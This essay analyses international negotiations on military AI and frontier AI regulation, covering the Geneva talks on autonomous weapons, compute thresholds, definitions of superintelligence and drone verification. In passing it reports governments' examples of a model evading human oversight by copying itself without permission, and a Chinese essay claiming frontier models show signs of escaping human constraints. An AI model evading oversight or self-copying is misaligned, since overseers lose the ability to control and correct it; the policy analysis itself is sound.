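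Russia wanted to delete the condition about anticipated effects. Its delegate asked who would decide afterwards whether a commander had forecast them correctly. That is a real difficulty, but it also arises with a rifle or a bomb, because the laws of war already require commanders to weigh expected civilian harm before an attack. Russia preferred to say only that people exercise control, directly or indirectly, in accordance with the laws of war, and to let each state choose the methods.

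The adopted report kept the chair's word order. When he summarized it a few days later, he described a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript.

### What disappeared in the last week

Human Rights Watch lists several provisions missing from the final report and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened it, but doesn't attribute each cut to a particular government. The open sessions show who asked for changes and why, but delegates settled much of the text in informal meetings.

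| What disappeared | Who objected in open session | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| References to design and development | Russia and the United States wanted to delete the main paragraph on this | Russia said that it duplicated the paragraph on legal reviews. The United States said that it was unclear what states had to do, and that merely taking the rules "into account" diluted them |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Russia and the United States; Turkey and the United Arab Emirates wanted softer wording | Russia said that nobody had defined the terms. The United States said that the law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon |
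| Ethical considerations | Israel and Russia | Israel said that the sentence mixed too many concepts. Russia wanted less detail |
| International law in general | The United States, Russia, Israel, Turkey and India | Most other bodies of law were not written to govern attacks |

The second row affects commanders most directly. Pakistan's delegate explained on 2 September why the text needed all four terms. A commander can't judge an attack's likely effects unless the weapon is predictable, and can't rely on that judgment unless the weapon behaves the same way each time. If something goes wrong, investigators need to trace and explain what the weapon did. Suppose the attack drone hits a bus after losing its video link. Without a record of what the software did, nobody could tell whether the pilot marked the bus or the drone switched to it.

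The December text did not include the four terms, but they were back in the draft by the summer. The chair then removed the word "adequately", which had qualified them. Turkey objected that nobody could guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns. Australia also wanted a qualifier, according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 2 September. Britain suggested dropping "traceable" because it usually refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, which overlaps with "explainable".

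The chair's revised draft of 3 September did the reverse. Chile's delegate noticed that it dropped explainability but kept the other three terms, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. The report the group adopted left out those three as well. "Adequately predictable" would have met Turkey's objection, and Russia had offered to work on definitions, so deleting all four terms went further than several of the stated objections required. But with a day left, deletion was the quickest way to get agreement.

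The change in the last row may be smaller than it looks. Human Rights Watch says the text now covers only international humanitarian law (the laws of war). But the chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", matches an American proposal that Norway thought would include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

### "Must", "should" and no verb at all

In August the chair removed "must" and "should" from the main control paragraphs, so the draft stated only what the measures "include". Norway's delegate called this "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Egypt complained that without a named subject and a verb of obligation, the measures read as a list of options. Israel, South Korea and India regarded them as examples, while Ireland and the ICRC considered them necessary in every case.

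The paragraphs on accountability still contained "must". Turkey asked to change "must ensure" individual accountability to "should ensure", or at least to "must uphold". Its delegate argued that the law had not settled who is criminally responsible when a machine selects and engages a target by itself. The chair replied that this difficulty was why the draft included terms such as traceability. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) makes the related argument that meaningful accountability requires people to have meaningful control. The final report affirms responsibility but omits some of the technical conditions for establishing it.

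States also disagreed about investigations. Under the draft, states "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. Russia called this interference in domestic affairs and wanted to delete the paragraph, while the United States considered such mechanisms good practice and preferred "should". Pakistan answered that states already have a duty to investigate serious violations, and that the draft let each state decide how.

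On 4 September Turkey's delegate said that the text's reference to "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. The second point was hardly controversial, since Ireland, Norway, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots had all accepted that control need not be constant and direct.

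Turkey's first point matters much more, especially together with its view that "must" only restates duties that each state already has. On that reading, replacing "should" with "must" gives no state a new duty.

### Promises that bind no one

Governments have also made political commitments on military AI outside the CCW. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India.

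The February version asked personnel to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", but the November version asked only for appropriate care. In Geneva in March 2026, American delegates again turned to care, proposing "good faith human judgement and care" instead of human control (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan's delegate later pointed out that a commander can be careful with a weapon that nobody can restrain, because care describes how a person behaves, while control requires an ability to act.

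The declaration also calls for legal reviews, testing, training, oversight by senior officials and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon's directive already covered most of this for autonomous weapons, so the United States did not have to change any of its weapons programs. A smaller military with no review procedure would have had to create one. No endorsing state appears to have cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of the declaration.

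The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| Summit | Document | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 states, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China |

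The Seoul document calls on states to maintain "appropriate human involvement", and the 2026 document affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Neither names a weapon or sets a limit that any existing weapon would exceed, and no signatory is known to have changed a program to comply. Support fell in 2026, after the texts had become more detailed, but the added detail may not be why the United States was absent, since it had also changed governments and grown more hostile to international rules on AI.

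Presidents Biden and Xi made a much narrower commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account, and neither account defined control or offered a way to check it. The United States had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

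The Lima commitment requires human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not restrict AI's role in informing that decision. If an AI early-warning system wrongly reported a missile attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, the commitment would still be satisfied because the president would make the decision. Neither country had announced plans to let a machine order a nuclear strike, and no known program had to change. The commitment could still be useful, because a future leader who wanted to automate that decision would have to break a public promise.

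### The case for flexibility, and the reply

The best argument for a flexible standard comes from Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, the ship could be sunk, because several missiles may arrive within seconds of each other. Czechia used a similar case to argue against limiting the number of engagements. Italy added that such a limit might lead armies to deploy more weapons, each making fewer attacks. A single time limit would not suit every setting either, since a long search in an empty sea may be safer than a short one in a city.

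Defenders of flexibility also say that the law already binds the commander. Whatever the GGE's report requires, an officer may not direct an attack at civilians or cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. France's delegate said that commanders must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, but the control they need to do this depends on the weapon, its mission and where they use it.

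Ireland replied that the CCW exists because general principles need elaboration when technology changes. The ICRC's position also shows that a requirement can be flexible and still binding. The ICRC wanted every user to be able to limit an autonomous weapon's duration and area of operation, but it did not prescribe how many hours or square kilometres. A ship's captain could set very different limits from an artillery officer, but both would need some.

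Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warns that the focus on legal compliance could downplay the broader importance of human control. Rosert and Sauer's point about the campaigners' legal argument applies here too, because if legal compliance is the only argument for human control, that argument weakens as the machines improve.

A standard that every current system meets can still prevent something worse, as the ban on blinding lasers did before armies had adopted them widely. Critics of flexible wording often say that such a standard restricts nothing, but Ireland itself said that existing military practice already met its proposal, and the ICRC said much the same of the control measures. A better test is whether anyone can describe a weapon that would fail the standard. Ireland's wording would rule out a munition that spends weeks searching for targets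 after one authorization, with no way for its owners to act on new information. Under "appropriate levels of human judgment", the owners could argue that they had exercised their judgment at launch. If each state chooses its own methods of control, as Russia prefers, it is hard to describe any breach.

Agreements with AI companies can have the same flexibility. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to relax terms that prohibited using its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Varella, the reported wording bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The United States denies that international law requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires human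 judgment rather than control. The clause may therefore prohibit very little unless another rule requires human control. The Pentagon can also change its own policy without renegotiating the contract.

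## How agreements and proposals define frontier AI, and what they leave out

Contracts like OpenAI's matter partly because most public rules on AI do not apply to armed forces. Governments kept military uses out of the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the work of the UN's new scientific panel. For civilian AI, governments and their critics have tried several ways to separate the most capable models from the rest.

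### Leaving out the military

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on AI. The key words below come from the text of that treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the EU Act (*Article 2*), and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). *Terms of reference* set up the scientific panel and an annual "global dialogue" on AI.

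| Instrument | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | Members need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" |
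| UN panel and dialogue | Their activities "are limited to the non-military domain" |

The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on how a system is used. According to *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that sells one system to both a bank and an army must comply with the Act, but the army's own use stays exempt. If the police borrow a military system, the Act applies to their use of it. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion restricts a toxic chemical by default, unless the holder has a permitted purpose.

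The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the position national governments agreed on 18 November 2022 also exempted national security, as a number of them wanted. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes minutes of a meeting that day at which France's representative said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France. A source in the European Parliament called this one of the toughest battles of the negotiation and said Parliament lost it.

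Recital 24 gives two legal reasons for the exemptions: the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and public international law is a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Two objections weaken the first reason. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher, told Maggiore and colleagues that the EU's top court has held private companies to EU law even when they act for national security, whereas the Act exempts such work whoever carries it out. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. The second reason is sound with respect to the laws of war, but states have not agreed on any binding rules specific to military AI. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer, expects the exemptions to change little in practice because national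 constitutions still protect people's rights.

The Council of Europe had a better reason for leaving out defence, because its founding statute of 1949 already places national defence outside the organization's scope. The drafters borrowed that wording, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. That reason doesn't apply to national security, which the convention also exempts, and the same report notes that many human rights treaties include national security in their scope. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, write that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of both, to match the AI Act. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the talks, told ANSA (2024) that such exemptions were "sensitive but sometimes necessary". The national security clause is milder than the one on defence. A government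 may still apply the convention to its security agencies, and they must respect international human rights law either way.

The convention also lets each government choose how to deal with private companies, a compromise reached after the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel reportedly wanted to leave them out. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found in interviews that American officials had no domestic law to guide them and didn't want to get ahead of Congress, which is plausibly a sincere reason for their position. European governments could accept loose wording because the AI Act already bound them to stricter rules. Of the first ten signatories, only Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies in full.

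Article 3(3) exempts research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore not apply to an extremely capable model that a company trains but keeps in the laboratory.

Successive drafts of the UN resolution turned the phrase "non-military domain" from a description into a restriction. In a June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase only described an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The next draft stated that the resolution itself did not touch military AI, which would arguably have left the panel's scientists free to discuss military uses on their own initiative. The draft of 17 July closed this gap by also limiting the activities of the panel and the dialogue to the non-military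 domain. The UN General Assembly adopted that wording without a vote on 26 August 2025. The drafts don't show which governments asked for the changes, or why.

Together, these exclusions leave the AI model in the headquarters almost unregulated. The EU Act may bind the company that sells the model to civilians, but not the officers who use it to rank targets. The convention doesn't cover that use, the UN panel may not study it, and paragraph 25 of the Geneva report leaves it out as long as an officer chooses each target. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* covers systems that support military operations, but it excludes the civilian domain and sets no limit on any system.

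### A frontier that moves with the best model

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The declaration described frontier AI by comparison with existing models. The term covered highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrow systems that could cause similar harm.

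"Today's" could refer to November 2023 or to the day someone applies the definition. Under the first reading, the frontier now includes many models, some small enough to run on a desktop computer. Under the second, only the latest few models qualify, and a model leaves the frontier when a rival releases a better one, even though the older model is as dangerous as before. Governments did not have to choose between these readings because the declaration imposed no duties that depended on the choice.

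The EU Act does impose duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. It classes a model as a "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya defines as abilities at least equal to those of the leading general-purpose models. Read strictly, this definition would cover only the most capable model and any that equal it. It would also leave a company unsure whether the duties apply until it has finished training the model and compared it with competitors' models. The Act therefore adds a number that a company can estimate in advance.

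### Counting operations

The usual estimate of training compute needs only two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to correct the parameters. For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the results are:

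- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 400 billion parameters: 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta released models of roughly these sizes in 2024. The first falls below the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and the second is well above it, although both were trained on the same amount of text.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers had to report models above that threshold to the government, and the threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also uses 10^26, but applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

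The lowest compute threshold by far is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require prior approval for those above 10^22.

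| Model | Training compute | MIRI draft (10^24) | EU Act (10^25) | SB 53 (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, from China: 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | Over | Under | Under |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Over | Under | Under |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Over | Over | Under |
| 1.2 trillion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^26 | Over | Over | Over |

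DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses 37 billion of them for each token, so the formula counts only those. A definition based on total parameters would class it as larger than the 400-billion-parameter model, which took about eleven times as much computation to train.

Governments accepted broad definitions of autonomous weapons when little depended on them. The compute thresholds show the reverse pattern. The 2023 order required only reports, but its threshold was above every model then known. MIRI's draft would ban training above a threshold that dozens of existing models had already exceeded, probably because MIRI has no AI industry to protect. Like a government's draft, it allows exceptions. A technical body could permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

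The EU's compute threshold is less rigid than a treaty limit would be. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 2026), a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. A company therefore gains less by staying just below 10^25 than it would under a flat rule.

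### Gaining ability without crossing the line

Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of worked answers. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this requires 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A company then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on those answers, which takes another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model may not equal the larger one, but it can be much better than a model trained from scratch with the same amount of computation.

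The student's official total depends on what the rule counts:

| What the rule counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Only the student's training | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| The student's training and the writing of the answers | 9.8 × 10^23 |
| Both of these and the teacher's own training | 3.7 × 10^25 |

The first two totals are below even the threshold for MIRI's ban, while the third is above the EU's threshold. A recital to the EU Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data but doesn't mention training the model that generates it. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

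Later training raises a similar problem. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further. On the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, this raised total training compute only from about 3 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, though R1 was far better at mathematics. SB 53 counts compute from later training toward the model's total. MIRI's draft sets a separate ban at 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the treaty, because stopping people from using models whose parameters are already public would be impractical. But its articles on definitions and training don't specify whether compute from successive runs is added together. Inspectors would see a series of runs at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, because each would need approval, but they wouldn't see a series at 9 × 10^21.

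A training threshold doesn't count computation at run time. The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If its owner lets it reason for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is still 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A state with large data centres can do this for millions of questions at once, so a rule on training alone favours whoever owns the most chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that heavier computation at run time could undermine their proposal, and say controlling it would take more invasive measures.

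### Which states gain from a fixed, falling or relative line

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a treaty that set a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would allow more capable models each year.

| Years after signature | A model just under a fixed line is as capable as one that would have needed this much at signature | Line needed to keep the permitted ability constant |
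|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

A fixed computation threshold favours countries with good engineers but few chips. American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips, yet DeepSeek trained a model close to the best of its time with a third of the computation set as the EU's threshold. If training above a fixed threshold were banned, latecomers could also catch up, because everyone could train better models each year but the leaders could not train bigger ones.

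A falling threshold would protect the lead of states that already have powerful models if the treaty let them keep those models, as MIRI's draft would. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their owners could keep using them. A country without one could not lawfully train its own, much as five states kept nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while the other parties agreed not to acquire any. A falling threshold would also reach universities and small companies within a few years. To slow this, the draft would also restrict research into more efficient training.

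A definition that is relative to the most advanced models puts the duties on the leading companies, which are currently in the United States and, some way behind, China. French, Indian or Emirati companies could avoid the duties indefinitely by staying just behind the leaders, even with models that would have counted as frontier AI two years earlier.

The effect of a limit also depends on who can change it. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the change would last only if the United States and China both agreed. Because better algorithms make a fixed limit less strict, either country could weaken the treaty by refusing to lower it.

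The EU's threshold is the only one of these numbers that several governments bargained over. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and preferred codes of conduct. France was home to Mistral AI, then the leading European developer. The compromise of December 2023 applied the strictest duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Mistral's models were below that threshold, while GPT-4 was thought to be above it. This looks like a definition written to protect a domestic company, but the protection didn't last. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Mistral had exceeded the threshold before the Act entered into force that August. A government that wanted lasting protection would have asked for a higher number or a test relative to other models.

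### Dangerous abilities

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models, much as the Bletchley Declaration does, but the main promise depends on what a model can do. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

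A separate statement by 27 governments and the EU gave examples of severe risks. One was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. China attended the summit but did not join the statement.

An ability test handles distillation and run-time computation better than a compute threshold does, because it covers any model that can design a pathogen, however the model gained that ability. The weakness of the Seoul version is that each company sets its own threshold, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and only one might find that its model had crossed the line. The commitments say that companies should take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company.

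The governments' example also refers to "non-state actors", so it covers a model that helps a terrorist group make nerve agent, but not one that helps a government weapons laboratory do the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention would forbid the laboratory's work anyway, but there is no equivalent ban on state cyberattacks, for example.

### Definitions of superintelligence

Campaigners have moved towards seeking a ban on an outcome, superintelligence. A public statement in October 2025, which gathered tens of thousands of signatures, called for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

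Article II of MIRI's draft treaty instead defines artificial superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Unlike the campaigners' definition, this would include an AI that could design an unstoppable virus but was poor at law and poetry, and exclude one that surpassed everyone at everything but could not overcome the world's defences.

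Neither definition helps an inspector much in advance, because nobody can safely test whether an AI could destroy humanity. Like China's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that meet five conditions, a ban that relied on such a definition alone would cover no existing system, so every government could support it and keep its own program.

Scher and colleagues avoid this by having the treaty presume that anyone who develops AI without authorization and in breach of the training limits is trying to create superintelligence, whatever they say their purpose is. The parties must also refrain from activities that "materially advance" towards it. In practice, the compute limits would decide most cases, and the definition would give the reason for the limits. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will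 be able to do before it is trained.

The draft's definition of AI is also deliberately broad, because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for a different method that the wording didn't cover. Its authors concede that the definition may cover a spellchecker. The articles on superintelligence and training make no exception for armed forces, unlike every instrument in the first table. No government has adopted the draft, so it is impossible to know which of these clauses would survive a negotiation.

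### What governments were proposing at the end of 2026

Governments had to defend the sector exclusions and the EU's threshold against other negotiators, but have not had to defend their more recent proposals on frontier AI in the same way.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' access to it through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. A foreign army could therefore use a restricted Chinese model over the internet but might not be able to install it at its headquarters.

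These exemptions suit Chinese companies, which have won foreign users by publishing their models' parameters, but that is weak evidence that China chose the exemptions strategically. Governments have another reason to exempt published parameters, because they cannot recall them from thousands of computers. The Biden administration made a similar exception even though the leading American companies mostly kept their parameters secret. Its export rule of January 2025 controlled models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless their parameters were public. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

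Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger too. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned in November that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The warning makes Chinese interest in some kind of limit more plausible, but a journal essay doesn't commit the government to a definition.

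In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. A government that rejects all such control does not need to argue for a narrow definition, just as Russia had little need for one while it could block any agreement in Geneva.

Britain has the most developed plan for a new agreement. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global AI deal, and presented the country as an honest broker. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

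The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for what Burnham calls the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

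The announcement warns about frontier models and about AI that improves itself without human direction, but it doesn't specify which models the guardrails would cover or whether they would apply to armed forces. A compute threshold would fit the second and third guardrails, because governments need to know which developers must report and accept checks. The fourth is closer to a test of how AI is used, and each government would have its own list of bad actors.

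Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control over AI systems. American delegates in Geneva rejected the term "human control" even for weapons, so they may well ask for different wording of this principle. Before the G20 meeting in Miami, Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards, which would give other governments a text to amend.

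## Checking a rule on autonomy in weapons

Britain wants independent experts to check how AI developers manage risks. The Geneva text on autonomous weapons has no such outside checks and relies on each state to review and test its own weapons and to investigate its own possible violations. Verification dominated many earlier arms control talks, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, finds it striking that it has played so small a part in the talks on autonomous weapons.

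A common argument for restricting what weapons can do, rather than how armies use them, works well for battleships and missile silos but much less well for autonomy. According to this argument, a rule is only as useful as the means of checking it, and capability tests are the easiest to verify. An inspector can examine a weapon at leisure, whereas someone has to witness or reconstruct how an army used it.

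### Rules that armies keep without inspectors

States regularly respect some weapons bans even though nobody inspects for compliance. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, give the examples of expanding "dumdum" bullets, fragments invisible to X-rays, and blinding lasers. Most of the laws of war also operate without inspections. Officers learn the rules, courts can punish violations, and an army that shoots prisoners has to expect that its own captured soldiers will be shot. For landmines and cluster munitions, a monitoring project run by campaigners does much of what an inspectorate would do.

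But none of those banned weapons would win a war. Autonomous drones might decide a battle, because they can react in a fraction of a second, faster than human pilots can. How much checking a rule needs therefore depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. Checking matters most for a rule against weapons such as swarms that could destroy a rival's air defences, because even an honest government has reason to cheat if it can't tell whether its rival is cheating.

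Altmann notes that some governments have called an agreement unverifiable to avoid arguing openly against arms control. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but it also proposed looking for technical ways to change that, so its objection was probably sincere.

### What an inspector could find in a drone

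Inspectors could check a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles fairly easily by looking for guns, bomb bays and attachment points under the wings, although small drones would be harder because a soldier can tape a grenade to a commercial one. But Altmann counts around 40 countries that own armed drones and doesn't expect them to give these up soon. Most proposals would therefore allow remotely controlled drones and restrict those that select their own targets. The same aircraft can do both, however. Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013 that converting a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one might take only a software switch, and that verifying the absence of an autonomous option was "virtually impossible".

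Suppose a state lets inspectors read its drones' software anyway. It has 1,000 drones, 50 of which carry a forbidden mode, and the inspectors choose 60 at random. The chance that the first drone is clean is 950 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 949 in 999, and so on. The chance that all 60 are clean is:

950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941 ≈ 0.042

The inspectors would therefore find at least one forbidden drone about 96 per cent of the time. If only 10 drones had the mode, a sample of the same size would include at least one of them 46 per cent of the time, and the inspectors would have to examine about 260 drones to raise that to 95 per cent.

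These figures assume that inspectors always recognize the mode when they see it. If they overlooked it half the time, the 96 per cent would fall to about 79. The figures also assume, far more importantly, that the drones don't change after the inspection. A state that kept the mode on a server and off its drones would pass even an inspection of all 1,000. As Altmann points out, it could upload a modified program soon after the inspectors left. A surprise second visit might catch this in peacetime, but an army could wait to load the mode until war began, when inspectors would be least likely to get in.

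A weapon's hardware provides some evidence of autonomy. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues that a drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated autonomously, and that the lack of a specialized AI chip is strong evidence that a drone cannot operate autonomously. The second claim is too strong, because Harpy was matching radar signals against a stored library in the 1990s, long before such chips existed, and Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

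Gubrud and Altmann expected large weapons programs to be hard to hide, because an army would need to test powerful autonomous weapons extensively before relying on them. But an army can openly test software that finds, tracks and ranks targets, since those functions are lawful in a drone whose pilot makes the final choice. It can also run some of the tests in simulation. Simulation is routine enough that Australia's delegate wanted the Geneva text to specify "realistic" simulations, according to the United Nations transcript.

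### What inspections give away

Reading the software would also show an enemy how to defeat the drone, for example by revealing which shapes it takes for tanks or how it responds to jamming. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control generally. They model one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat covertly if:

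[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded.
- S is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance.
- G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if caught and punished.
- k is the cost of the attempt.

The left side is the reward a state can expect to lose by cheating, either because monitors catch the attempt or because others learn of the finished weapon. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

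With invented values of 10 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, monitors must be able to detect at least 44 per cent of unfinished attempts if a secret attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and at least 76 per cent if the chance is 15 per cent. Faster arming therefore requires closer monitoring. A state can add an autonomous mode quickly once its drones have the sensors and processors.

Closer monitoring also reveals more secrets. Suppose inspectors who could detect more than 60 per cent of attempts would also learn enough to jam the drones, and their government would rather use this knowledge than keep the deal. An agreement is then possible in the first case but not in the second. Part of the reward for compliance is the money both sides save by not arming. That saving was large for battleships, but copying software costs almost nothing.

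Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from three settings:

- Iraq had suspended its unconventional weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that concealed the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow.
- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspections would show how weak its forces were.
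- The United States and the Soviet Union abandoned the idea of inspecting anywhere at any time when they negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They accepted narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

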